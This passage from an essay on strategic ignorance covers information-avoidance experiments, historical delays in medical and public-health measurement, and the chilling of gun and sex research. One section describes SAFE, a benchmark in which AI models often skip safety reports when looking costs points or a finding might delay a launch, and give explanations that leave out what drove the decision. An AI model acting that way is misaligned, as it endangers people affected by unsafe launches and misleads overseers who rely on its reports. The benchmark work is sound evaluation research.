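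If 40% of people avoid the information and self-image explains between 19% and 34% of that avoidance, then roughly 8 to 14 people in 100 avoid it to protect their self-image. This calculation mixes results from different experiments, but the 12% who paid to stay ignorant fall in the same range. This evidence suggests that when a colleague never looks at a result, inertia is a more likely reason than guilt.

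### AI models that can skip a safety report

An AI agent that decides whether to run a check faces a similar choice. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduces SAFE, a benchmark that tests how models make this choice. The prompt gives the model a professional role, such as a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage assistant. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that later fails loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns nothing. The model can launch without inspecting the safety evidence, or inspect it and then halt, proceed, or proceed after a partial fix.

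The benchmark has 900 scenarios, which combine five fields of work, three probabilities of a problem, four levels of severity, five conditions for the cost of inspecting and three ways of presenting the evidence. Tafveez ran each model five times on every scenario. The table covers only the scenarios that offered a named report, and gives the share of runs in which the model inspected.

| Model | Overall | Negligible problem | Severe problem | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
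| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Every model except Opus inspected much less as the penalty for inspecting rose from 0 to 60 points. Severity also made a large difference. The models inspected most when a severe problem was likely, even though that problem was bias against a protected group, which carried legal exposure and which a company's lawyers might prefer not to have on record. The severe cases differed from the milder ones in both the kind and the amount of harm, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of the two.

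The probability of a problem had a much smaller effect, which is odd because the models nearly always justified their decisions by weighing expected gains and losses. If a hidden problem were certain to make the launch fail, finding it would save 150 points, so inspecting would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. If inspecting deducts 60 points, a model that did this calculation would skip the inspection at 10% and inspect at 70%. The prompts don't give the chance that a problem leads to failure, so there is no single correct answer. Still, raising the probability from 10% to 70% changed no model's inspection rate by more than 21 percentage points.

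Tafveez then tested whether models avoid evidence because finding a problem would oblige them to fix it. The test used 50 scenarios, some of them chosen because the models had already wavered on similar ones. When models lost no points for looking and took on no obligations, all four always looked. Deducting 60 points for looking cut the rate to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

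In one condition with no penalty for looking, the prompt required the model to deal with any problem it found and warned that this might delay or cancel the project. GPT-5.5 and Opus still always looked, but Sonnet's rate of looking fell to 90% and o3's to 40%. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the warning, Sonnet returned to 96% and o3 to 86%. When models lost 60 points for looking, adding the duty and the warning made GPT-5.5 and Opus look more often, perhaps because the wording made looking seem like part of the procedure.

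Tafveez concludes that the models mostly avoided evidence because of its price or the threat to the launch, and that this weakens the case for strategic ignorance. That is right if strategic ignorance means shielding one's conscience, since the experiment gives little sign of that. But a company that refuses a free test because the result might prevent a launch is also choosing ignorance strategically, for profit, and o3 behaved much like such a company.

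The models' explanations don't settle the matter. A separate AI model sorted the reasons they gave for skipping and found none that treated ignorance as useful, but the explanations often left out things that had affected the decision. Tafveez took cases in which a model had declined to look through vague background records and rewrote the prompt to mention a possible report. This reversed between 48% and 80% of the selected decisions, but the models mentioned the change in only 20% to 68% of their new explanations. When the probability was raised, Sonnet mentioned it in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in 30% of cases.

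After inspecting a report, the models usually responded sensibly. When a finding called for a halt, o3 halted 88% of the time and the others at least 93%. Opus inspected most often but had the lowest overall halt rate, 53%, which Tafveez takes as evidence that seeking information and acting cautiously are separate traits. The comparison is a little misleading because Opus opened many reports on negligible problems that o3 skipped, and those reports gave it less reason to halt.

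### What the experiments can say about companies

The dollar game shows that some people avoid knowing even when no employer or lawyer encourages them to. Removing every legal penalty for knowledge would therefore probably still leave some useful tests undone. But the 40% figure cannot be applied to an AI company, because changing the screen layout can shift it so much in the laboratory.

Some differences between the laboratory and a company suggest that avoidance would be worse in a company. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information more when it costs more to get, when being fair is expensive, and when they are short of time. An evaluation team in the last week before a launch may face all three conditions. But the choosers in the laboratory were anonymous, while colleagues, auditors and sometimes judges may ask employees what they knew, so employees might avoid information less.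 Grossman and van der Weele recall that Enron's top executives pleaded ignorance of fraud after telling the company's lawyers not to inquire into its accounts. The judge told jurors that they could treat deliberately closing one's eyes to the obvious as knowledge.

Companies also make many decisions in groups, which the original game does not test. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, an experiment about climate change mitigation, compared people who chose alone with people who voted. In every setting, selfish choices were less common when people could see the effects on others from the start, though the size of the difference varied. This gives some reason to expect that committees will also choose more selfishly when they can avoid seeing those effects, but a vote among strangers is very different from a decision by a safety team with a manager and a deadline.

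A larger difference is that the choosers in these experiments knew exactly what they were declining to learn and could have had the correct answer instantly. Someone at an AI company has to think of the test, find money for it, decide how hard to try to elicit the behaviour, and defend an uncertain result. A team can avoid an unwelcome answer at any of these stages without deciding not to know.

SAFE has a similar limitation, because its prompts tell the model that evidence may exist and offer it the choice to look. Tafveez acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would notice on its own that something was missing, and that models may behave differently when a task looks less like an evaluation. The rates also aren't evidence about the companies that made the models. For example, Opus inspected 96% of the time, but this doesn't show how willingly Anthropic's staff look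 for bad news. The results are more directly relevant to a company that lets AI agents decide which checks to run. Such a company could hide a known fault in its own project records and count how often the agents find it, with and without a warning that finding one might delay the launch.

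## Case histories from medicine and public health

In the dollar game, people chose not to learn a fact that the experimenter already knew. Doctors and governments have also put off collecting facts that nobody knew, and any harm fell on the public. Four twentieth-century cases concern sexual behaviour during the AIDS epidemic, injuries that parents inflicted on small children, pain in newborn babies during surgery, and surgeons' results. Each measurement was eventually made, so we can see what people had been missing, but it is harder to say how much of the delay came from people being discouraged from measuring.

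### Sexual behaviour during the AIDS epidemic

In the mid-1980s, American health officials didn't know how many men had sex with men, how many of those men also had sex with women, or how many partners most people had. They needed these figures to predict how far HIV would spread beyond the gay men and drug users among whom it was already common. The only large study of American sexual behaviour was Alfred Kinsey's, published in 1948 and 1953, and its sample was not representative.

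The Reagan administration began to push for a national survey of sexual behavior in 1987, as a member of the University of Chicago team that designed it recalls in *Sex in America*. The White House budget office, which approves government questionnaires, asked why a large health survey that covered AIDS had no questions about anal intercourse. It had none because the Census Bureau wouldn't let its interviewers ask them. Several health agencies therefore urged the Chicago team to hurry.

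The team planning a national survey of sexual behavior was nearly ready to start interviewing in 1989 when conservative politicians noticed the project. Senator Jesse Helms objected most loudly, and the budget office received thousands of protest letters. To make the survey acceptable, the team cut its questions about fantasy and masturbation and agreed not to question couples who said they had been married and monogamous for ten years. In 1991, the Senate voted 66 to 34 against funding such a survey. Officials at the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development then felt forced to withhold a grant they had already awarded.

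Both sides expected the survey to find a lot of sex. Many gay activists and journalists accepted that 10% of the population was gay, a figure they traced to Kinsey. Conservatives feared that the researchers would inflate the figure to help the gay rights movement. Almost everyone assumed that after the sexual revolution any new figures would be higher than Kinsey's.

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that eight private foundations eventually paid for the survey and that the team restored the questions it had cut. The 1992 interviews found much less sexual activity than the researchers had predicted. About 80% of adults reported at most one partner in the past year. In a related 1988 survey, only 2.5% of men and 1.5% of women reported a same-sex partner in the past year. A team member at first suspected a fluke, but surveys in several countries kept producing similar results. Journalists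 treated the findings as good news about American morals.

A mistake about the size of a group can badly distort a forecast. Suppose a fifth of gay men carry the virus. If gay men are 10% of all men, infected gay men are 2% of all men, but if they are 2.5%, the figure is only 0.5%. The real error was probably less than fourfold, since some men would have hidden their partners from an interviewer and others were gay but had no partner that year.

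The team member estimated that the political battle delayed the research by two to three years. It also cut the sample from a planned 15,000 people to about 3,400. If half the people in each sample were men, and 2.5% of those men had had a male partner in the past year, the smaller sample would have included about 42 such men instead of about 190. Forty-two men are enough to show that the group was small, but too few to learn much about how its members behaved.

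The British government unexpectedly withdrew its money for a national sex survey too, but the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, replaced it. Interviewers questioned 18,876 people in 1990 and 1991, according to *Changes in sexual attitudes and lifestyles in Britain through the life course*, which describes the results as urgently needed for preventing and predicting the spread of HIV. Large surveys are slow even without political opposition. France's national AIDS research agency had itself requested a survey, but *History of national sex surveys in Europe* shows that the French interviews began later than the British ones. The British researchers took until 1994 to publish, the same year as the Americans.

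Other facts weaken the case against the politicians. The American government had largely neglected AIDS for six or seven years before it asked for a survey, and Helms's campaign can't explain that delay. The 1988 survey had already supplied some of the basic figures. Gay communities at the centre of the epidemic had largely changed their behaviour without waiting for national data. Earlier figures would have improved forecasts and helped officials decide where to spend money, but nobody knows how many infections they would have prevented.

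### Injuries to small children

Until 1962, doctors had no agreed diagnosis for small children beaten by a parent, so they couldn't count the cases, although they did see the injuries. In 1860 the French doctor Ambroise Tardieu published a detailed study of cruelty to children. In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey described six children with both long-standing bleeding around the brain and damaged bones. According to *A Multispecialty Approach to the Identification and Diagnosis of Nonaccidental Trauma*, none of the six had a clear history of an accident that could explain the damage.

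No law stopped doctors from asking how a child was injured, but social convention may have discouraged them. The English doctor James Parkinson described head injuries from parents' "corrections" and cautiously advised parents to refrain. *From Pachymeningitis Hemorrhagica to Abusive Head Trauma*, a history of the diagnosis, suggests that he may have worried about seeming to interfere in private family affairs, but allows that he may simply have expected other doctors to dispute the connection between the corrections and the injuries.

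Doctors also had a respectable alternative explanation, because the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow had attributed this kind of bleeding to inflammation of the brain's lining. The paediatrician Finkelstein and his colleagues carefully recorded bleeding around the brain together with bleeding in the eyes, now a familiar sign of abuse, but concluded that these were two separate conditions. They seem to have found it hard to imagine that someone could badly injure a baby and say nothing.

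X-rays let doctors check a parent's story against the child's bones. In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his co-authors published "The Battered Child Syndrome" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Kempe argued that parents gave no history of injury because they were too embarrassed to admit what had happened. Crane (2015), in *The bones tell a story the child is too young*, describes how British specialists took up the idea and how, for a time, the X-ray seemed to offer objective proof. But an X-ray can't show who broke a bone. By 1970 doctors were asking social workers and policy makers for help, and the term "battered child syndrome" was falling out of use even as concern about child abuse grew.

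The delay until 1962 was 102 years if it began with Tardieu and 16 if it began with Caffey. The shorter figure is fairer, because Tardieu had no X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered only in 1895. Caffey's six cases were still thin evidence for accusing parents of a crime, and a careful doctor might have wanted more. Signs of abuse can also have innocent explanations. For example, hair loss from someone pulling a child's hair can look like the result of a disorder in which children pull out their own. Embarrassment probably did slow doctors down between 1946 and 1962, but Caffey had already made the crucial observation, and his colleagues may have been more reluctant to conclude that parents were abusing their children than to take the X-rays.

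### Pain in newborn surgery

As late as the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. One common operation closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that should shut by itself after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from that decade, which found that 77% of newborns who had this operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Doctors had little evidence on whether these babies suffered, or whether they would have recovered better with stronger drugs.

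The muscle relaxant made such evidence harder to get. It paralyses a patient without dulling pain, so a baby in agony couldn't move or cry. Refusal training can hide an AI model's abilities in much the same way.

Professional custom and a fear of side effects were enough to discourage the study of newborn pain, and nobody seems to have campaigned against it. According to *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain*, the American Medical Association maintained in 1848 that newborns couldn't remember a painful stimulus, and many health professionals in the 1980s still took babies' reactions for reflexes. *Fetal Pain*, a review of the wider debate, adds that doctors who withheld pain relief cited the risks of opiates, not evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. A doctor could therefore accept that newborns might feel pain and still withhold opiates.

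In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published a trial with 16 premature babies having surgery to close the ductus arteriosus. All of them received nitrous oxide, and some also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl had raised stress hormones for up to 24 hours after surgery. They also needed more help breathing and had more circulatory and metabolic complications. Anand's team later studied 36 newborns having other operations, and found that stress hormones peaked at lower levels in those who received the anaesthetic halothane.

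The trial was very small, with sixteen babies, and it measured stress hormones, which can rise in a patient who feels nothing, rather than pain. But the babies who received the anaesthetic did better, so its supposed risk was no longer a reason to withhold it. Doctors could decide whether to give an anaesthetic without first settling what a newborn experiences.

Jill Lawson's premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthetic and died some time afterwards, and she made his story public. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) credits her, along with the research, with helping to change this practice.

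The length of this delay is hard to determine. Counting from 1848 gives 139 years, but surgeons of that time had barely begun to use anaesthetics on adults. Researchers also lacked a good way to measure pain in someone who can't talk. The first validated scale, which scores a baby's facial movements, dates only from the 1980s, as a psychologist who helped develop it recalls in *Personal perspectives*. The lack of a scale may have been a result of the old belief as well as a cause of the delay, since few people would develop a scale for something they think doesn't exist.

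Knowing that newborns feel pain didn't end it either. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia* reports that babies in intensive care undergo about ten painful procedures a day and receive pain relief for fewer than a quarter of them, even if a mother's touch counts as relief. It tested whether morphine helps infants during such procedures, which was still an open question thirty years after Anand's trial. Although the older doctors were wrong to operate without anaesthetics, it is difficult to know which drugs help a newborn, as they believed.

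### The results of surgery

At the start of the twentieth century, American hospitals seldom checked whether their operations had worked in the long run. Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, said patients assumed that "of course somebody is looking into this important matter". He wanted every hospital to follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked. Under his "end result" system, which Donabedian (1989) describes in *The End Results of Health Care*, staff recorded each patient's symptoms, diagnosis, treatment and complications on a card, and added the result every year until it was clear. A committee would then examine each failure and decide its cause, such as a surgeon's poor judgement, missing equipment, an incurable disease or bad luck.

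Codman's system threatened senior surgeons, because hospitals promoted them by length of service and he wanted to promote them by results. In 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General and applied to return as surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better than other surgeons' patients. The hospital ignored his letter, according to his own account, quoted in Warshaw (2014). The next year he chaired a medical society meeting on hospital efficiency and unveiled a cartoon. It showed the residents of a rich Boston neighbourhood as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to Harvard's doctors while the hospital's trustees wondered whether to tell the truth. Codman lost friends, income, the chairmanship of the society and his post at Harvard.

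Patients and the doctors who referred them meanwhile had to rely on a surgeon's titles and the hospital's standing. Codman tried to show what they were missing by publishing the results of his own small private hospital. Russell (2025) counts 123 adverse outcomes among its 337 patients. A British reviewer of an earlier set of 270 cases, in *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), called the notes on successes and failures "extraordinarily frank". The records also led Codman to list conditions he would no longer treat because his results had been poor. These included certain broken collarbones in young women who wore low-necked gowns, after he had left one such patient with an unsightly lump.

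Codman also helped start a national effort when the newly founded American College of Surgeons made him chairman of its committee on hospital standards in 1913, according to the College's *The "Minimum Standard" Document*. The College later inspected hospitals and promised in its *Yearbook* to publish the findings early in 1919. Only 89 of 692 hospitals with at least a hundred beds had met its standard, which a later College address described as simple. The results then burned in the basement of a New York hotel, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Century Old QI Lessons*.

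The inspectors had checked whether a hospital had a qualified medical staff, held regular meetings to review cases, kept written records, and had a laboratory and an X-ray department, so the burned papers would not have shown patients which surgeons were good. The public still learned how many hospitals had failed, but the burning kept it from learning which ones. In December 1919 the College adopted its Minimum Standard, the first in a line of rules that led to modern hospital accreditation.

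No one can identify a moment when Codman won the argument with his figures. As late as 1989, Donabedian described the accreditors' new interest in measuring hospital performance as a return to Codman's principles after long neglect. That was nearly eighty years after Codman explained his idea to a colleague in 1910. Public scorecards for individual surgeons came even later.

Codman blamed the First World War, and thought his plans might have succeeded without it. He said the follow-up system was flourishing even at Massachusetts General, so his opponents hadn't suppressed it completely. Codman had also insulted the people he needed to persuade, and he stood to be promoted if they agreed. His own hospital was on average no more than half full, and he came back from the war in debt.

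His comparisons were also scientifically weak because he didn't adjust them for how sick the patients were. Suppose two surgeons each lose 2% of their easy cases and 20% of their hard ones. If hard cases make up a tenth of the first surgeon's patients and half of the second's, the first will lose 3.8% of all patients and the second 11%, even though they are equally good. Codman's system dealt with this by judging each failure separately, but that didn't help outsiders compare surgeons. A skilled surgeon who took the hardest cases therefore had an honest reason to object to publication.

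A similar project that threatened nobody in particular provides some evidence that discouragement mattered. In 1920 Codman organised a registry of bone cancers, which the American College of Surgeons describes as the first cancer registry in the United States. Its committee collected X-rays and microscope slides and soon found that many of the supposed cancers were something else. Surgeons were willing to have their diagnoses checked when the purpose was to learn about a disease. But a registry of one rare cancer costs far less than following every patient in every hospital, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the threat to surgeons' reputations mattered.

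### Semmelweis had the numbers

Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at Vienna's General Hospital in the 1840s, is also famous for being right before his peers accepted his ideas. Unlike Codman's hospital, his already kept the records he needed.

The hospital had two maternity clinics, separated by a thin partition. From about 1840, medical students trained in the first clinic and midwives in the second. Between July 1840 and October 1846, 2,117 of 18,793 patients in the first clinic (11.3%) died of childbed fever, according to *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, which reanalyses the records. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* reports a rate of around 3 to 4% in the second clinic. If the hospital had kept only a combined total, and the clinics were about the same size, its records would have shown a single rate of about 7% and hidden the difference that needed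 explaining.

The difference in death rates between the two clinics was well known. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, an 1852 medical journal article, reports that the government appointed a committee to explain it. In 1846 the investigators blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen. Semmelweis was not convinced. He tried having women in the first clinic give birth on their sides, because women in the second clinic did, but the death rate stayed the same.

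In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis's friend Jakob Kolletschka died of an infected cut from an autopsy, with symptoms like those of the mothers dying in the maternity ward. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying something from the dissecting room to the ward, and had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the death rate for the two maternity clinics together was 1.3%. After he left Vienna in 1850, the first clinic kept up the washing only half-heartedly. By 1854 the death rate had climbed to 9.1%, according to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*.

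Semmelweis's critics had better reasons than the popular story suggests. The death rate in the first clinic had already fallen to 4.9% in the five months before April 1847, when nobody was yet washing in chlorine, so the washing can't explain the whole improvement. Semmelweis also refused for years to publish. Friends spread his idea but, as *Ignaz Semmelweis* explains, left out that living patients could pass on the infection as well as corpses. Opponents took the omission as a reason to dismiss him.

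Semmelweis's ward figures let him test his idea and let later researchers check it. More counting would have done little to persuade his opponents, who objected to his conclusion. When Codman claimed better results than his colleagues, nobody could tell whether he was right, because his colleagues had no comparable records.

### What the cases leave out

People remember the measurements that proved useful. Suppose researchers are discouraged from running a hundred studies, eventually run them all, and find something important in five. Historians will write about those five, and their readers may conclude that discouraged studies nearly always matter, when only one in twenty did. If Anand's trial had found that fentanyl killed premature babies, doctors might now cite it as evidence that caution was justified.

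Histories also leave out studies that were successfully discouraged, because nobody learns what those studies would have found. The remembered cases can show that discouraged measurements are sometimes worth making, and roughly how this happens, but they are weak evidence of how often.

The length of a delay does not measure the damage either, because the longest delays are the hardest to attribute to discouragement.

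| Case | Longest delay a critic could claim | Delay that discouragement clearly explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American sex survey | About 40 years, from Kinsey's studies to 1992 | Two to three years |
| Injuries to children | 102 years, from Tardieu to Kempe | Unclear, but perhaps some of the 16 years after Caffey |
| Newborn pain | 139 years, from 1848 to Anand's trial | Unclear |
| Surgical results | Nearly 80 years, from Codman's idea to the late 1980s | Unclear |

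The American sex survey is the case least open to these doubts. Neither cost nor method explains why the government's own survey never happened, because the researchers had a design, a questionnaire and a grant, and they interviewed people once private foundations replaced the government's money. Health agencies had asked for the figures in advance, so their importance was clear at the time. Conservatives spent years blocking the survey without knowing what it would show, and it found fewer gay people than Kinsey's work had led people to expect, a result that would have suited them.

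But the sex survey is much weaker as evidence of harm. It was delayed by two or three years and lost most of its sample, and it is uncertain how this affected the epidemic. Anand's trial gives good reason to think that newborns did worse without an anaesthetic, but nobody is known to have blocked such a trial earlier. None of the four cases has strong evidence both that discouragement stopped a measurement and that people suffered as a result.

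A better test would start by listing studies that were blocked or abandoned under pressure, without knowing what any of them would find. Researchers could then carry out as many as possible and count the useless results along with the important ones.

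## How much research is lost to bans and self-censorship

Abandoned studies leave few records, so they are hard to list. Researchers have instead estimated the loss by comparing what a field published with what they would have expected it to publish, or by asking scientists what they gave up. Either method may detect a chilling effect, in which people fear punishment and give up research or speech that nobody has forbidden. A well-known American example began with a clause in a budget.

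### A clause against advocacy

In the mid-1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, spent about $2.6 million a year on gun violence research. Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, accused the agency of "an emotional antigun agenda". In 1996 Congress adopted his condition that none of the CDC's injury-prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Congress has renewed the Dickey Amendment, or something close to it, every year since, and in 2011 it extended the restriction to every agency in the health department, according to *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (Schwartz, 2019).

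CDC officials told Congress's auditors that they had never read the ban on advocacy as forbidding data collection or scientific studies. They cut back on gun research mainly because of money. An early version of the 1996 bill would have reduced the agency's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had reportedly spent on gun research the year before. Congress ultimately left the total budget unchanged but directed the same amount to research on traumatic brain injury. Officials also learned that more cuts could follow if the gun research continued.

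The amendment's wording gave officials another reason for caution, because it didn't define where research ends and advocacy begins. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues explain in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that evidence linking gun ownership to health harms had prompted the amendment. If such a finding could count as promoting gun control, an official couldn't know whether a study was safe to fund until the results were in. An official who wilfully spends money that Congress has not provided for the purpose can face up to two years in prison. The CDC could have asked the auditors to rule on a study in advance, as Schwartz points out, but a favourable ruling wouldn't have protected its next budget.

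The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, came under the same restriction in 2011. It told the auditors that it did not find the clause so limiting, and it continued to support work on firearm safety. Since the wording was much the same for both agencies, the budget fight of 1996 probably did more than the clause to deter the CDC.

Gun-rights advocates reject the idea that Congress suppressed science. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, in the magazine America's 1st Freedom, argues that Congress never banned research, and that the CDC and its grant recipients had campaigned for gun control for more than a decade. The article is right that the law did not ban research. If it is also right about the campaigning, Congress had a good reason to forbid advocacy, but taking away the whole research budget penalised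 careful studies along with biased ones. A legislator who thought the entire programme was biased might have seen no other way to stop it. Dickey himself came to regret the result, according to *Arkansan ushered in guns research curbs* (Lockwood, 2018).

Later attempts to clarify the law did not undo the damage. In 2013 President Obama directed the CDC to study the causes of gun violence, if money was available. In 2018 Congress noted in a statement attached to the budget that the CDC had the authority to do so. PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line* reports that one congresswoman said this essentially repealed the old restriction, but researchers said she was going too far.

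### Predicting research from deaths

To estimate how much gun research was missing, Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, compared guns with the other leading causes of death in the United States. They took the 30 causes that killed the most people between 2004 and 2014, leaving out vague categories such as "all other diseases". For each cause they added up federal research grants and counted papers in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, from 2004 to 2015. They then fitted a line through all 30:

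log(funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

The constants a and b are the values that make the line fit best. The logarithms let a single line cover both hernias and heart disease, whose death rates differ more than a hundredfold. A cause far below the line receives much less money than its death rate predicts. Stark and Shah fitted a second line for papers in the same way.

Gun violence received $22 million in research funding over the twelve years, 1.6% of the $1.4 billion predicted from its death rate. It was the subject of 1,738 papers, 4.5% of the 38,897 predicted. Relative to its death rate, gun violence had the fewest papers of any cause of death and the least funding of any except falls.

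These predictions rest on the assumption that research should rise with deaths in the same way for every cause, which might be wrong. Cancer research needs laboratories and long drug trials, while a useful study of shootings may need only police records and a statistician. Money also does more good where researchers have promising ideas, and there may be few of these for a common cause of death. On the other hand, guns kill many young people and injure far more people than they kill. Stark and Shah think the gap would probably have been even wider if they had counted years of life lost or disability.

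The death counts are also open to dispute. Stark and Shah wrote that guns killed about as many people as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but that gun violence research received 0.7% as much money. The Trace's *Young scientist compared gun deaths to other leading causes* (2017) reports that this angered critics, although Stark said that he had no political agenda and had earned National Rifle Association patches as a child. The comparison is rough because sepsis often kills people who were already ill with something else, and the official statistics may then attribute the death to the earlier illness.

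The research counts are also incomplete, because federal grant records don't cover grants from private foundations and a medical database misses many papers by criminologists and economists.

Politics may not explain all of the shortfall in gun research. Research on falls received even less money relative to deaths, though no politician has campaigned against it. Stark and Shah describe injury research in general as undersupported, and cite an article on firearms from 1986, ten years before the amendment. But gun research also had less funding and fewer papers than research on car accidents and poisonings, so a general neglect of injuries can't be the whole explanation.

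The size of the CDC's old programme suggests that the lost $2.6 million a year was a small part of the gap. The table compares the prediction with what researchers would have received under different budgets, without adjusting for inflation.

| Federal funding over twelve years | Total | Share of the $1.4 billion predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What researchers actually received | $22 million | 1.6% |
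| The same, plus the CDC's old $2.6 million a year | $53 million | 3.8% |
| $25 million a year, the combined CDC and NIH budget since funding returned | $300 million | 21% |

Restoring the old programme would have more than doubled the funding but closed less than 4% of the shortfall. The amendment may have had a larger indirect effect, because the programme might otherwise have grown and young scientists may have avoided a field without grants. Stark and Shah's method can't detect either effect, since it compares causes of death over a single period.

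Ladapo and colleagues used a design better suited to the question. They tracked the number of papers on firearms and young people before and after 1996, and compared the change with that for other leading causes of death. According to Stark and Shah's summary, firearm papers increased less than expected between 1991 and 2010. Long-standing neglect of injury research can't easily explain a change in the trend, but another development at about the same time might, such as the fall in American gun deaths during the 1990s.

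### After the money returned

In March 2019, a House subcommittee held its first hearing on gun injury research since 1996, according to Rasouli in *House Subcommittee Holds First Gun Injury Prevention Hearing in Over 20 Years*. The House then approved a bill that kept the Dickey Amendment but gave $25 million each to the CDC and to NIH research on behaviour. The agencies ended up with half that, $12.5 million a year each. Common Dreams (2025), a news site, reports that federal funding returned in 2019, while The New York Times (2026) reports that the research returned in 2021.

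Congress has continued to provide the money. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that the CDC and the NIH again received $12.5 million each for 2026, although both the president and the House had proposed cutting the CDC's share to zero. A Senate committee told the CDC to make sure its awards went to "ideologically and politically unbiased research projects".

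But scientists can't spend an appropriation until an agency awards them a grant. In July 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration had met Biden-era obligations but had funded no new gun research and awarded none of the $12.9 million in grants announced under Biden in 2024. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House hearing that he considered gun violence a matter for law enforcement, not public health. By then, layoffs had removed an estimated three-quarters of the staff of the CDC's Division of Violence Prevention, according to the University of Michigan's *CDC data is helping combat gun violence*.

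Some researchers looked for money elsewhere. The Trace (2026) reported that a state-funded centre in New Jersey raised its yearly grants from about $700,000 to $1.1 million and received far more applications than usual. The extra $400,000 is less than 2% of the $25 million federal budget for gun research. In mid-2026, although the law had been clarified and the federal appropriation restored, American gun researchers had hardly any prospect of a new federal grant.

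### Scientists whose grants politicians attacked

Counting papers can reveal a gap in research but not why scientists left it. Joanna Kempner's interviews about avoided research contributed to the idea of undone science. She also surveyed people who had a specific reason to be afraid.

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. He lost by two votes. That October, after a hearing about ten grants, a congressional staff member sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and cancelled none.

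Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of these researchers and then sent a survey to all 162 whose grants had come under attack. Eighty-two replied, a response rate of 51%. They reported these changes in response to the controversy:

| Change | Share of the 82 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Removed "red flag" words from later grant applications | 51% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
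| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research | 4 people (5%) |

The most common response was to reword how a study was described, which may have prevented very little research. One scientist said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often recommended such rewording. Other changes affected the science. One researcher who had planned to study single people with minority sexual preferences studied married heterosexual couples instead.

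Disguised titles also make the loss harder to measure. Kempner couldn't check her respondents' accounts by searching the NIH's database for sensitive words, because half of the respondents had been removing those words. If gun researchers did the same, a count like Stark and Shah's would somewhat overstate the shortage of gun research.

About 14 of the 82 respondents dropped a study. The share among all 162 people would be 9% if none of the 80 who didn't reply had dropped one, and 58% if all of them had. The true share is probably well inside that range, but it is hard to guess whether people who didn't reply were more or less likely to have dropped a study. Three people refused to take part because they feared that a court or Congress might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to tell their stories.

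We also can't be sure that the controversy caused the changes. Respondents were recalling decisions from the previous two or three years, during which they had won and lost other grants, and scientists often drop studies for ordinary reasons. Kempner therefore makes no causal claim. Her survey had no comparison group, such as researchers in the same field who weren't on the list. Even that comparison could understate the effect, since those researchers may have been frightened too.

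By contrast, about one in ten respondents said the attack had made them more committed to finishing and publicising their work. 74 of the 82 respondents had already applied to the NIH again, since few other funders could pay for large studies.

### Psychologists who keep their views to themselves

Scientists can also have reason to fear one another. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 scholars for *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* to find out which conclusions they considered taboo, then chose ten. These included the claims that genetic differences explain at least 10% of the variance in racial differences in intelligence test scores, and that transgender identity is sometimes the product of social influence. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 highly ranked American universities to give their opinions anonymously. Only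 470, just over 10%, answered any of the questions.

For each conclusion, professors rated from 0 to 100 how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting, such as a conference. The averages ranged from 26 for the effect of demographic diversity on performance at work to 50 for the evolution of sexual coercion. These averages don't show how many professors were reluctant. An average of 40 could mean that everyone was somewhat reluctant, or that 40% were extremely reluctant and the rest not at all. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had changed or withheld a study, so its results can't be compared with Kempner's 17%.

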